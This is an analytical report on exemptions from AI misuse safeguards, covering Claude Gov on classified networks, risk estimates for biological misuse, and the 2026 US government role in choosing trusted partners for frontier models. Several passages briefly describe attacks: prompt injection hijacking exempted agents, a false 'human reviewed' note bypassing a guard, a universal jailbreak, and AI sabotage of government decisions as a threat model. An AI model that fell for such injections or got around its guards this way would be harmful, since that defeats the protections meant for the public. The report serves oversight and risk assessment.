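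Anthropic has considered a related danger for biology, in which a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page) hijacks an exempted customer's agent. The company thinks anyone is extremely unlikely to get meaningful help with a weapon this way. It argues that criminals already have a strong financial motive to hijack agents for free computing, and that no large operation of this kind is known to have succeeded. This argument is sensible for bulk theft, but weaker for an attacker who needs only one exempted agent and is willing to spend months on it.

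There is some evidence on the other side. In a survey of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described cases involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the known abuse came mostly from widely available models. But far fewer people could use Mythos models, so there would have been fewer cases even if their users were just as likely to misuse them.

### Evidence to request

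The most useful evidence would be a planned test of monitoring. With the developer's consent, testers could use exempted accounts to make harmless requests that imitate a weapons project, without warning the reviewers. The share of testers who finished before the developer stopped them would be a direct estimate of s. If the developer stopped the tester in every one of about 60 independent trials, the assessor could be roughly 95% confident that s was no higher than 0.05, at least for attackers who behaved like the testers. Running 60 trials is practical, whereas demonstrating a sufficiently low m would take millions of users.

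Outsiders can do this kind of work. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. There is no comparable published test for exempted customers. METR (2026) also reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research, but not its section on biological weapons and exemptions.

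An assessor should also ask the developer to show that the number of answers its models produced without a guard check equals the number that went to approved exemptions and authorised internal tests. The contractor platforms would have left up to 133 million answers unexplained. The count of unchecked answers has to come from the servers that run the models, because a fault that turns off a guard may also turn off the guard's records.

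| Evidence | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | The share of exempted traffic reviewed, by product and cloud service, and how often the review misses planted examples |
| Detection times | Days from the first harmful request to discovery, listed separately from the time taken to respond |
| Compromised accounts | Every exempted account or key stolen, how long the thief could use it, and who noticed |
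| Log retention | Full transcripts kept for longer than the developer usually takes to discover misuse |
| Delegated vetting | The standards that contractors and customers apply when they choose users, and the results of checks on them |
| Number of users | A ceiling on exemptions, with the total risk the developer expects at that ceiling |

Publishing some of this, especially the monitoring coverage, would help attackers. The developer could show those details to an assessor in confidence and publish only the totals.

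If a developer can't or won't provide evidence about s, the assessor should set it to 1. Under the illustrative figures, dangerous users would then have to be twenty times rarer among exempt users than among the public, which no vetting record could show. The developer could still argue that the exemption was worth the risk because the users were few and the research valuable, but it could not claim equivalent assurance.

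## Whether government agencies qualify by default

No framework gives government agencies a trusted-access exemption just for being government agencies, and most public bodies have to apply as any other organisation would. The large exception is Anthropic's service on the US government's classified networks. In February 2026, the company was willing to serve Claude there without classifier guards to anyone with network access and a security clearance (the government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information).

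### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for national security work in June 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that Anthropic based them on feedback from government customers and that they could run in top secret environments. The Washington Times (2025) reported that national security agencies were already using them and that only people who worked in classified environments had access. Anthropic also made the models less likely to refuse to work with classified material. Intelligence analysts need that, but it doesn't necessarily mean the models are less likely to refuse requests about making weapons.

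Anthropic described the exemption in its February 2026 Risk Report. Claude Gov ran on AWS Secret and AWS Top Secret, isolated networks that Amazon operates for the US government. Users needed a Secret or Top Secret clearance and could connect only from places that met the government's security standards. Anthropic was willing to serve its models on these networks "without classifier guards required" to as many authorised users as it had capacity for. It noted that millions of people hold such clearances.

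That figure is the number of people who could qualify. Anthropic did not publish the number of actual users. Many cleared people never use these networks, and an agency could restrict Claude to a few offices or ask for the guards to stay on.

Members of the public using a comparable model would have been subject to the stronger protections. According to the report, Claude Gov's model is a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most capable model that Anthropic served to the public without those protections was the older Claude Sonnet 4.

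Some government users have a good case for the exemption, such as weapons analysts and biodefence scientists who need to ask many of the questions that the guards block. But the exemption covered everyone on the classified networks, including any Army supply clerk with a Secret clearance. The test of need that Anthropic applied to large private customers would have excluded a drug company's accountant, and Anthropic did not explain why it treated government users differently. The networks' isolation offers some justification because it makes accounts much harder to steal, but it doesn't show that a supply clerk needs to ask about virology.

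It is unclear how much of the service survived 2026. During their dispute, Anthropic promised to help the Pentagon make a smooth transition, which suggests that military users were going to lose Claude. Civilian agencies may have kept it. The export controls that the Commerce Department agreed to lift around the start of July applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The same outlet, Nextgov/FCW, had reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5. An assessor should ask Anthropic whether Claude Gov still runs, and compare the February terms with those in the August Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July.

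### What a clearance investigates

When someone applies for a security clearance, US investigators check their criminal record, debts, drug and alcohol use, foreign contacts and past handling of protected information. They may also interview the applicant's friends and colleagues. Officials then judge whether the person is loyal and reliable enough to be given secrets, and the government keeps checking records for signs of trouble. These checks go far beyond what Anthropic does for private customers. It checks a drug company's legitimacy and security, but has not said that it looks into the finances of individual scientists.

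A clearance is therefore good evidence that someone won't sell their account to a foreign spy, but much weaker evidence that their work requires dangerous biological information. Government rules limit classified documents to people who need them for their work. Those rules don't cover a model's general knowledge of viruses, which isn't classified, so nobody has to decide whether a particular user needs it.

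A clearance also provides no information about the agency. The investigation does not cover the agency's purpose, whether the law allows a particular project, or what orders its staff might receive. In its 2024 plan for exemptions, Anthropic intended to weigh both the benefit of a partner's use and the partner's trustworthiness, but a clearance addresses only the trustworthiness of individuals.

The harm test that Anthropic added in November 2025 would also be hard to apply to defence and intelligence agencies. A reviewer can compare a vaccine company's research with its stated aims, but these agencies do some of their work in secret, and some of that work is meant to harm an adversary. Anthropic did not say in its February report whether it had applied the test to any agency using Claude Gov.

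Clearances sometimes fail even at judging individuals. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence researcher with a clearance, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before the case could go to trial. One case can't show how common such attackers are, but it shows that the threat from cleared scientists with laboratory access is not purely theoretical.

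Anthropic's arrangement thus combined delegated vetting with default qualification. The government vetted each person, and everyone who passed and had access to the network qualified automatically. As far as the published account shows, nobody vetted the agency itself. Anthropic also relied on outside firms to vet the contractors who used its models without biology guards, with poor results. The government's clearance process is much stricter than those firms' hiring checks, but Anthropic does not control it either, and here the organisation doing the vetting is also the customer.

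### Classified networks as third-party environments

In May 2025, Anthropic said it met its criterion for models that run in other companies' environments because its guards were consistent across environments and its access controls were uniform. By February 2026, that no longer described Claude Gov well.

Both statements may have been accurate when Anthropic made them. In May 2025 only Claude Opus 4 had the new guards, and the first Claude Gov models may not have been powerful enough to need them. One could also argue that the guards work the same way wherever they are turned on, and that an exemption is a separate matter. The claim about uniform access controls is harder to defend. Anthropic reviewed private customers itself, but on the classified networks it accepted the government's decision about each person and did not require anyone to show a need for access. Its February list of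 changes since May 2025 does not mention Claude Gov, though Anthropic redacted one of the five items.

Monitoring is likely to differ too. The May 2025 report says that Anthropic reviewed logs in every environment, with "some technical implementation differences". Those differences could be large on an isolated network, because Anthropic's usual systems can't connect to it. Someone with a clearance would have to read the logs inside the network, or the government would have to agree to release them. The February report lists monitoring of trusted customers as a safeguard, but doesn't say whether that monitoring covers Claude Gov.

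Federal agencies monitor their own classified networks for insider threats and may well notice strange behaviour sooner than a company would, but they mainly look for spies and leaks. An assessor would need to know whether anyone also searches Claude Gov prompts for signs of weapons work, and whether Anthropic hears about the results.

Withdrawing the exemption could also be difficult. On its own servers, Anthropic can turn an exempted customer's guards back on by changing a setting. On an isolated network, someone would probably have to bring in the guard software and install it with the operator's cooperation. Anthropic could refuse to supply newer models, but a model already on the network might keep running until Amazon or the government turned it off.

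Isolating these networks is the strongest replacement control, but there is some evidence against relying on it completely. US intelligence agencies tested a Mythos model on highly secure government systems, and it identified vulnerabilities within hours, according to Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official Finley quotes said that finding the flaws did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Neither account names the networks that host Claude Gov. The tests also gave the government a chance to repair what the model found.

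### Applying the risk formula to two million users

The N × m × s formula multiplies the number of users by the share who are dangerous and by the chance that a dangerous user succeeds. It shows how much the risk depends on the quality of the clearance process. The table assumes two million users, a round number representing a large part of the cleared population. The other figures are again hypothetical.

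| Group of two million | m | s | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public users, guards on | 1 in 1 million | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Cleared users, no guards or monitoring, as dangerous as the public | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 2 |
| Cleared users, no guards or monitoring, ten times safer | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cleared users, no guards or monitoring, twenty times safer | 1 in 20 million | 1 | 0.1 |
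| Cleared users, no guards, monitoring stops half, ten times safer | 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The clearance process screens out many people with violent records or extremist ties, so it may make dangerous people twenty times rarer among cleared users, which is the reduction needed. But cleared users are also more likely to have relevant training, and nobody has measured the overall effect.

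Even if the process is that good, the exemption raises the total risk. The same unusually safe users would produce one expected success every ten years without the guards, compared with one every 200 years (0.005 a year) with them. Under the same assumptions, the exemption for the life-sciences company, with 10,000 users, would add only a two-hundredth as much risk. Anthropic set no limit on the number of Claude Gov users apart from its capacity, so in principle the risk could keep growing with that number.

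### Orders from above

The calculation counts people who decide on their own to cause harm. In a government, one leader can direct many users at once to cause harm, even if none of them had any harmful intent that an investigator could have found.

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that leaders order a unit of 1,000 people to work on a prohibited weapon. Such orders would add an average of one dangerous user a year. Under the table's most favourable assumption, independent wrongdoers among two million cleared users add only 0.1 a year. Orders would then account for about ten times as many dangerous users on average, even though most years would have no such order.

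The average also understates the problem, because the 1,000 people would make one joint attempt rather than 1,000 separate ones. With money, laboratories and a division of labour, they would be far more likely to succeed than a lone attacker.

Better clearance checks would not reduce this risk, because everyone in the unit could pass them. They might even make the programme easier to hide, since they select people who keep secrets. Monitoring by the agency would not help much if the monitors answered to the same leaders.

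Other protections, which a clearance does not measure, might stop such an order. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits these weapons, US law makes it a crime to develop them, and officials can refuse an illegal order or report it to an inspector general or to Congress. The United States also gave up its offensive programme in 1969. These are good reasons to think the risk is low for this government and this type of weapon. But a treaty alone is not enough, since the Soviet Union joined the same convention and secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons.

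### How the threat models treat states

Anthropic's biology safeguards are aimed at individuals and small groups with basic technical training, not at governments with their own weapons scientists. Someone working through that threat model would therefore not have had to ask whether a state might misuse an exemption.

A reasonable argument for leaving states out starts from an assumption in Anthropic's August report that AI would add little to a well-resourced group's ability to make known weapons, because such a group could probably make them anyway. If so, lifting the biology safeguards for the US government would add little to what its leaders can already do. thezvi replies that making such work much easier still matters. The argument also applies only to the government as a whole, not to a cleared individual who lacks its resources and could gain as much from the answers as anyone else.

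Other parts of Anthropic's frameworks do mention states or groups with comparable resources, as the table shows.

| Threshold | Whom the model might help | Planned or recommended protection |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3, version 2.2 (2025) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Protection against misuse and theft by non-state adversaries |
| CBRN-4, version 2.2 (2025) | Moderately resourced state weapons programmes | A stronger standard, to be specified later |
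| Known weapons, version 3.4 (2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds | A strong argument covering individuals and fairly small teams |
| Novel weapons, version 3.4 (2026) | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | A strong argument covering well-resourced attackers |
| Automated research, version 3.4 (2026) | Any user or team, including those backed by top-tier states | A strong argument that none becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |

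The clearest recognition that a state could be the one making the weapon came in March 2025, when Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold. Anthropic expected models at that level to need stronger protections, called ASL-4, but had not yet said what they would be. In 2026 it replaced CBRN-4 with a threshold for novel weapons, which refers to a well-resourced team and no longer names state programmes.

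States may still be part of the novel-weapons threat model, since it describes an attempt that would violate international agreements, which mainly bind governments. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor would make such an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance of success at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon or accidentally release it at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these ranges gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Ten actors would bring the total to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the overall range that thezvi reports. thezvi thinks the estimate for attempts is too low if the actors include large nations that expect to succeed. An assessor would care a great deal whether the actors include a government with exempted access.

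The recommendation on automated research in version 3.4 comes closest to covering a government customer. It applies to harm through ordinary use of a product as well as theft, and it makes no exception for friendly states. But it is a recommendation to the industry, and it concerns a level of research automation that Anthropic's models had not reached by August. Anthropic's own plans for that level cover security, internal monitoring, alignment and testing, and include no rule for government users.

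In the same part of the policy, Anthropic recommends that AI developers be able to stop even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, expressly including the chief executive, from causing a catastrophe. The recommendation addresses orders from the top of an AI company, but the reasoning would apply equally well to the head of an agency with exempted access.

Version 3.4 also mentions government use of AI as a future setting in which the model itself could commit sabotage, with the government as the potential victim. An assessor of Claude Gov should consider that danger too, since the February report's sabotage scenarios include interference with decisions in major governments.

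### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work in August 2026 through a FedRAMP-authorised version of ChatGPT Enterprise. FedRAMP is the US programme that checks whether cloud services are secure enough for federal agencies. It doesn't assess whether an agency should get models with fewer safeguards, so the authorisation is not evidence of an exemption.

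If OpenAI wanted to loosen safeguards for an agency, it would have to make the same case under its Preparedness Framework as for a company. The framework doesn't specify whether a clearance is enough.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is no more specific. It requires a safety case before general release, and a private service on a classified network may not count as a general release. A government deployment could therefore receive less scrutiny than a public product, unless Google chose to write a separate safety case.

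xAI's example of a future Grok whose full functionality government agencies might use is the nearest thing in any framework to default qualification. But it is only an illustration, and the company doesn't say whether "full functionality" would include answers that its safeguards block for everyone else.

### Government testing institutes

Anthropic has given two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, deeper access than most exempted customers receive so that they can test its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company supplied models with every level of protection from none to the full set. Some were "helpful-only" versions, trained to answer without refusing. The testers also received the guards' scores for their prompts, details of known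 weaknesses and lists of specific prohibited requests.

The institutes needed an unprotected model to see what a harmful answer looks like, so they could check whether an attack on the protected model produced one that was just as good. They found that a false note claiming a human had reviewed the conversation could bypass an early guard entirely. They also developed a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the one flaw. According to thezvi, the August 2026 Risk Report suggests that the UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

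The institutes' access doesn't show that governments qualify by default. They obtained it through voluntary agreements, for a defined task that strengthens the public safeguards, and the staff involved are specialists, not everyone with a clearance. Anthropic's framework had also treated safety testing as a separate case since 2024. An intelligence agency could not cite the institutes' access as a precedent for using an unguarded model in its own operations.

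Testing has its own risks, as the UK institute's July 2026 runs against real targets showed. After similar incidents in other organisations' test environments, Anthropic asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices, and stated no exception for governments. Leaks are another risk, because an attacker could learn from the institutes' notes how to defeat the safeguards.

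CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). An assessor should ask whether the testers' findings stay separate from decisions about access, and whether other agencies can get the unprotected models through CAISI.

Finley reports that the intelligence agencies that tested Mythos on classified systems got access by a different route, Project Glasswing. Their task was defensive, similar to those of the private partners, so their participation is weak evidence that governments get special treatment.

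### Allied governments, US states and police

Allied governments ordinarily can't use the Claude Gov exemption because it requires a US clearance. A British official with the highest UK clearance would not qualify, even though the UK investigation is comparable to the US one. The published terms contain no procedure for recognising another government's vetting.

Foreign agencies can apply for other programmes as organisations, but the US government may still be able to block their access. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Finley, the order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries, so on its face it would have covered staff at the UK institute that helps test Anthropic's safeguards. An allied government that built its cyber defence around an exempted model could lose access to it even if neither that government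 nor Anthropic had done anything wrong.

Within the United States, few state and local officials hold clearances. Their agencies could buy ordinary products, and federal agencies without classified networks are in much the same position. Anthropic's *Claude for Government is now generally available* announces a service whose name is easy to confuse with Claude Gov. The February exemption named only the two classified networks, so an agency that uses Claude for Government should not assume that its safeguards have been lifted.

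This produces odd results in biology. A state laboratory trying to identify a new virus would have to apply for an exemption and show which scientists needed it. Its clear public purpose and trained staff should make approval easy, but it may not have time for an application during an outbreak. Yet a cleared federal employee with no scientific duties could have used an unguarded model without applying to Anthropic.

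Police forces would have a weak case for a biology exemption but a stronger one for cybersecurity. The lower tiers of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes cover ordinary work such as analysing malware from a ransomware attack, and a force could apply as any organisation would. A warrant may make it legal to break into a suspect's phone, but the suspect hasn't given the permission that OpenAI's programme requires. To use Anthropic's models for this, a force would need an exception to the usage policy as well as an exemption from the guards.

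## When the government decides which customers are trusted

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their trusted users themselves. That month President Trump signed an executive order that let developers work with the government to select the early users of powerful models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. On 26 June, Anthropic and OpenAI began offering their newest models only to organisations on lists that officials had approved or at least seen.

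### The order of 2 June

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, deals with models that have advanced hacking abilities. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of those abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joins the framework can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners.

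The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to receive the model. The order requires safeguards for the developer during those 30 days, including confidentiality, protection against insiders and limits on use. It includes no step for deciding whether a particular agency should have the model. Federal agencies therefore qualify for early access by default once a developer joins, although the order doesn't entitle them to a version with fewer misuse safeguards.

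The order gives two purposes for choosing partners: promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These provisions suggest who might qualify, but the order sets no criteria for partners and doesn't name the official who approves them.

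The relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company left off the list could not rely on it to challenge the decision.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Even for Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use, Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of each person with access.

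Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could gain access to Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

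The immediate cause was a warning from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

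Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, asks why a dangerous flaw would be acceptable in American hands. One weakness of nationality as a test of trust is that it excludes a British hospital's security team but admits an American criminal. Officials may have been worried about American users too, and used export law, which reaches only foreigners, because it was the quickest tool available.

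It is unclear whether the department had the legal power to act. Export-control experts told Reuters that customers use AI models remotely, which the export rules don't cover. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom Brown quotes, thought the legal basis was at least plausible on its face, because the 2018 law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic complied under protest and the department withdrew the directive 18 days later, so the question was never resolved.

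A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, the approval protected the company for three days.

### Two lists of approved customers

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

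Fable 5 stayed offline, although it is the same model as Mythos 5 with safeguards turned on. The department was evidently relying on who the users were rather than on the safeguards. It also dropped the nationality test for listed organisations, so their foreign employees could now use Mythos 5. In effect, it trusted those organisations to choose their own staff, as Anthropic had trusted outside firms to choose its contractors.

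Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but the published parts of his letter don't identify them, and Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. An assessor therefore can't use the letter to show equivalent assurance. The reports also don't mention a limit on the number of users at each organisation.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) used milder words, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". By that description, officials might only have received the names, whereas approval means they could have rejected some. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful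 AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) supports the Associated Press account, reporting that the government approved each name individually.

OpenAI kept its safeguards on for these customers and warned them to expect some blocked requests, so they received a restricted release but no exemption. Organisations on Anthropic's list received both a restricted release and an exemption.

The restrictions ended quickly. On 30 June Lutnick announced that exports of either Anthropic model no longer needed a licence (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release, according to Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies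 on notice* (2026).

### The trusted partner programme

In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the government would continue to decide who got the most capable models (summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit approval for the partner lists of their cybersecurity programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

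A White House official replied that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily. This doesn't quite contradict CNBC, because approving a customer is different from approving a release. The claim that participation was voluntary is harder to accept so soon after the June directive. A developer may be legally able to refuse, but it has seen what the government can do to a model already on the market.

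Officials finished the framework on 1 August and showed it to selected companies three days later. They have described it publicly only in general terms, and most of its known details come from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers would keep a model in a high-security environment during the government's review, limit their employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several officials would take part in the review. It was unclear which organisations would count as trusted partners, or whether foreign governments could.

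The companies commented on a draft, but officials did not let them photograph the final version. They have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The final version also had no process for telling the public about incidents that advanced models cause before their release, so the public might never learn of one that happened during a trusted partner's early access.

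Members get a model before the public does. A bank or a power company can use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool, and may also gain a lead over competitors. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

Developers have been less enthusiastic. OpenAI said it accepted the June restrictions because they were the best way to get to a wide release within weeks. Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards and releases as part of the talks that restored Mythos 5. Semafor reported that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the framework.

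The framework excludes open-weight models, which limits how much protection a list can provide, although The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering including them. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable on at least one benchmark, according to The Next Web. An attacker the government kept off the list could use such a model instead, so the list is most useful when American models are well ahead.

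The steps taken so far under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on 29 September, don't settle who counts as a trusted partner. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards could affect trusted access if they require auditors to check how a company grants and monitors exemptions.

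By December the US government also had a formal role in Anthropic's own programme. The Specialized Access tier requires a review with the government, but the two lower tiers don't. This suggests that officials don't examine every security professional who applies.

### The NSA as judge and customer

A developer can decline to join the framework, but it can't stop the NSA from designating its model. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the NSA may or may not share its assessments with the developer. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the agency decides by "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

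The NSA also wants the models for itself. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba did not say which companies were involved or what kind of access the agency wanted. The NSA could use a model through the developer's service, run a copy on government computers, or receive one only to test the security of classified networks. As with Claude Gov, a copy on government computers would be the hardest for the developer to monitor.

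The NSA already uses a version of Mythos experimentally. Defense One, citing New York Times reporting, said the agency uses it to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model can find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A separate directive from June told defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.

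Involving the NSA in testing makes sense because few organisations know as much about hacking, and some of what it knows about foreign attackers is secret. But a low threshold for covered models would give the government early access to more of them, so the agency that sets the threshold stands to gain from setting it low. A second conflict is that trusted partners are supposed to find and repair vulnerabilities, while an intelligence agency sometimes prefers to leave one unrepaired so that it can exploit it. Under the order, the NSA advises on the clearinghouse that decides which repairs come first.

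The published checks on the agency are mostly internal. Its director must consult other officials before designating a model, but all of them work for the president. Kosiba said that people at the NSA would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with surveillance law and its own rules. The logs that the August framework requires could expose an employee who misused a model under review. None of these checks gives anyone outside the executive branch a say in whether the agency should have a particular model or what it should use the model for.

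The developer has such a say in principle, since it can withhold access, but doing so after the June directive would take some courage. The directive also briefly cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, but only as a side effect of a dispute between Anthropic and another department.

### The security case

The best argument for a government role is that only a government can check a customer's owners and staff against classified intelligence about foreign spies. A company can check the customer's registration, security and past behaviour, but it can't see that intelligence. Semafor reported concern in Washington that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Government vetting, if done well, should reduce the share of exempted accounts that hostile states control.

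The government also has less reason than a developer to approve a doubtful customer for revenue, and it can compare applicants across developers. If OpenAI expelled someone for misuse and they applied to Anthropic the next day, a shared list might catch them. It is not known whether officials make such comparisons.

Both advantages are strongest in cybersecurity, where the likely attackers include foreign intelligence services. They are weaker in biology. A lone virologist with bad intentions and no foreign ties would probably pass government vetting, and the model tests under the June order don't cover biological risks.

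Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the framework is still changing, according to The Daily Signal. Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. That distinction seems right, because an attacker who knew the test questions could train a model to fail them deliberately. Publishing who chooses the partners and how a rejected company can reapply would help an attacker very little.

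### Objections from companies and critics

OpenAI complied, but wrote in June that government control over access should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a wide release, but the restriction did hinder defenders. For 13 days, only about 20 organisations could use GPT-5.6 Sol to look for flaws in their own systems.

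Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and said the June directive met none of these conditions. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, similarly complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, without a legal basis or oversight.

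Even the administration's allies disagreed. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, had blamed Anthropic for alarming officials by presenting Mythos as a cyber weapon. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that by the end of June, Sacks was warning that limits on access to American models would undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race. Abroad, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile and argued that it undermined global safety.

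Critics also fear favouritism. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened. The example shows why secrecy matters more for a list of customers than for a technical test, because nobody can see who was left out of an unpublished list. The left-leaning think tank conceded that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

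Some suspect that the directive was retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The two sides were still in court when Lutnick acted. By mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California had ruled that one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a security risk was unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court had upheld a parallel designation. Neither ruling concerned the export controls. The timing supports the suspicion, but the government lifted the controls within three weeks and also restricted OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon.

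Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes abuses of executive power, brought the most direct legal challenge to the secrecy. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the suit, which the group filed on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the programme, and sought a preliminary injunction to get them sooner. The defendants are the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy, but not the NSA.

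A complete victory would release documents to the public but would not change how officials choose partners. The government can also withhold properly classified material from such requests, so the benchmark would probably stay secret. But if written criteria exist, releasing them would let a rejected company check whether officials had followed them.

A week later, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), reports that they argued secrecy helps the biggest developers keep their lead, because officials had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the briefings. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government may also be publishing fewer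 test results. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking about reports that the government had told CAISI, its civilian AI testing centre, to stop publishing its findings.

### Company vetting and government vetting compared

| | Companies' own programmes | Government selection |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published in outline, in most detail for cybersecurity | None published for trusted partners |
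| Appeal | Largely at the company's discretion, but a rejected customer can try a competitor | None in the June order; officials can change Anthropic's list at any time |
| Publication | Tiers, permitted uses and a few totals; most customers unnamed | Framework and lists of partners unpublished |
| Conflict of interest | The company sells access to the customers it vets | The government uses the models, and is in court with one developer |

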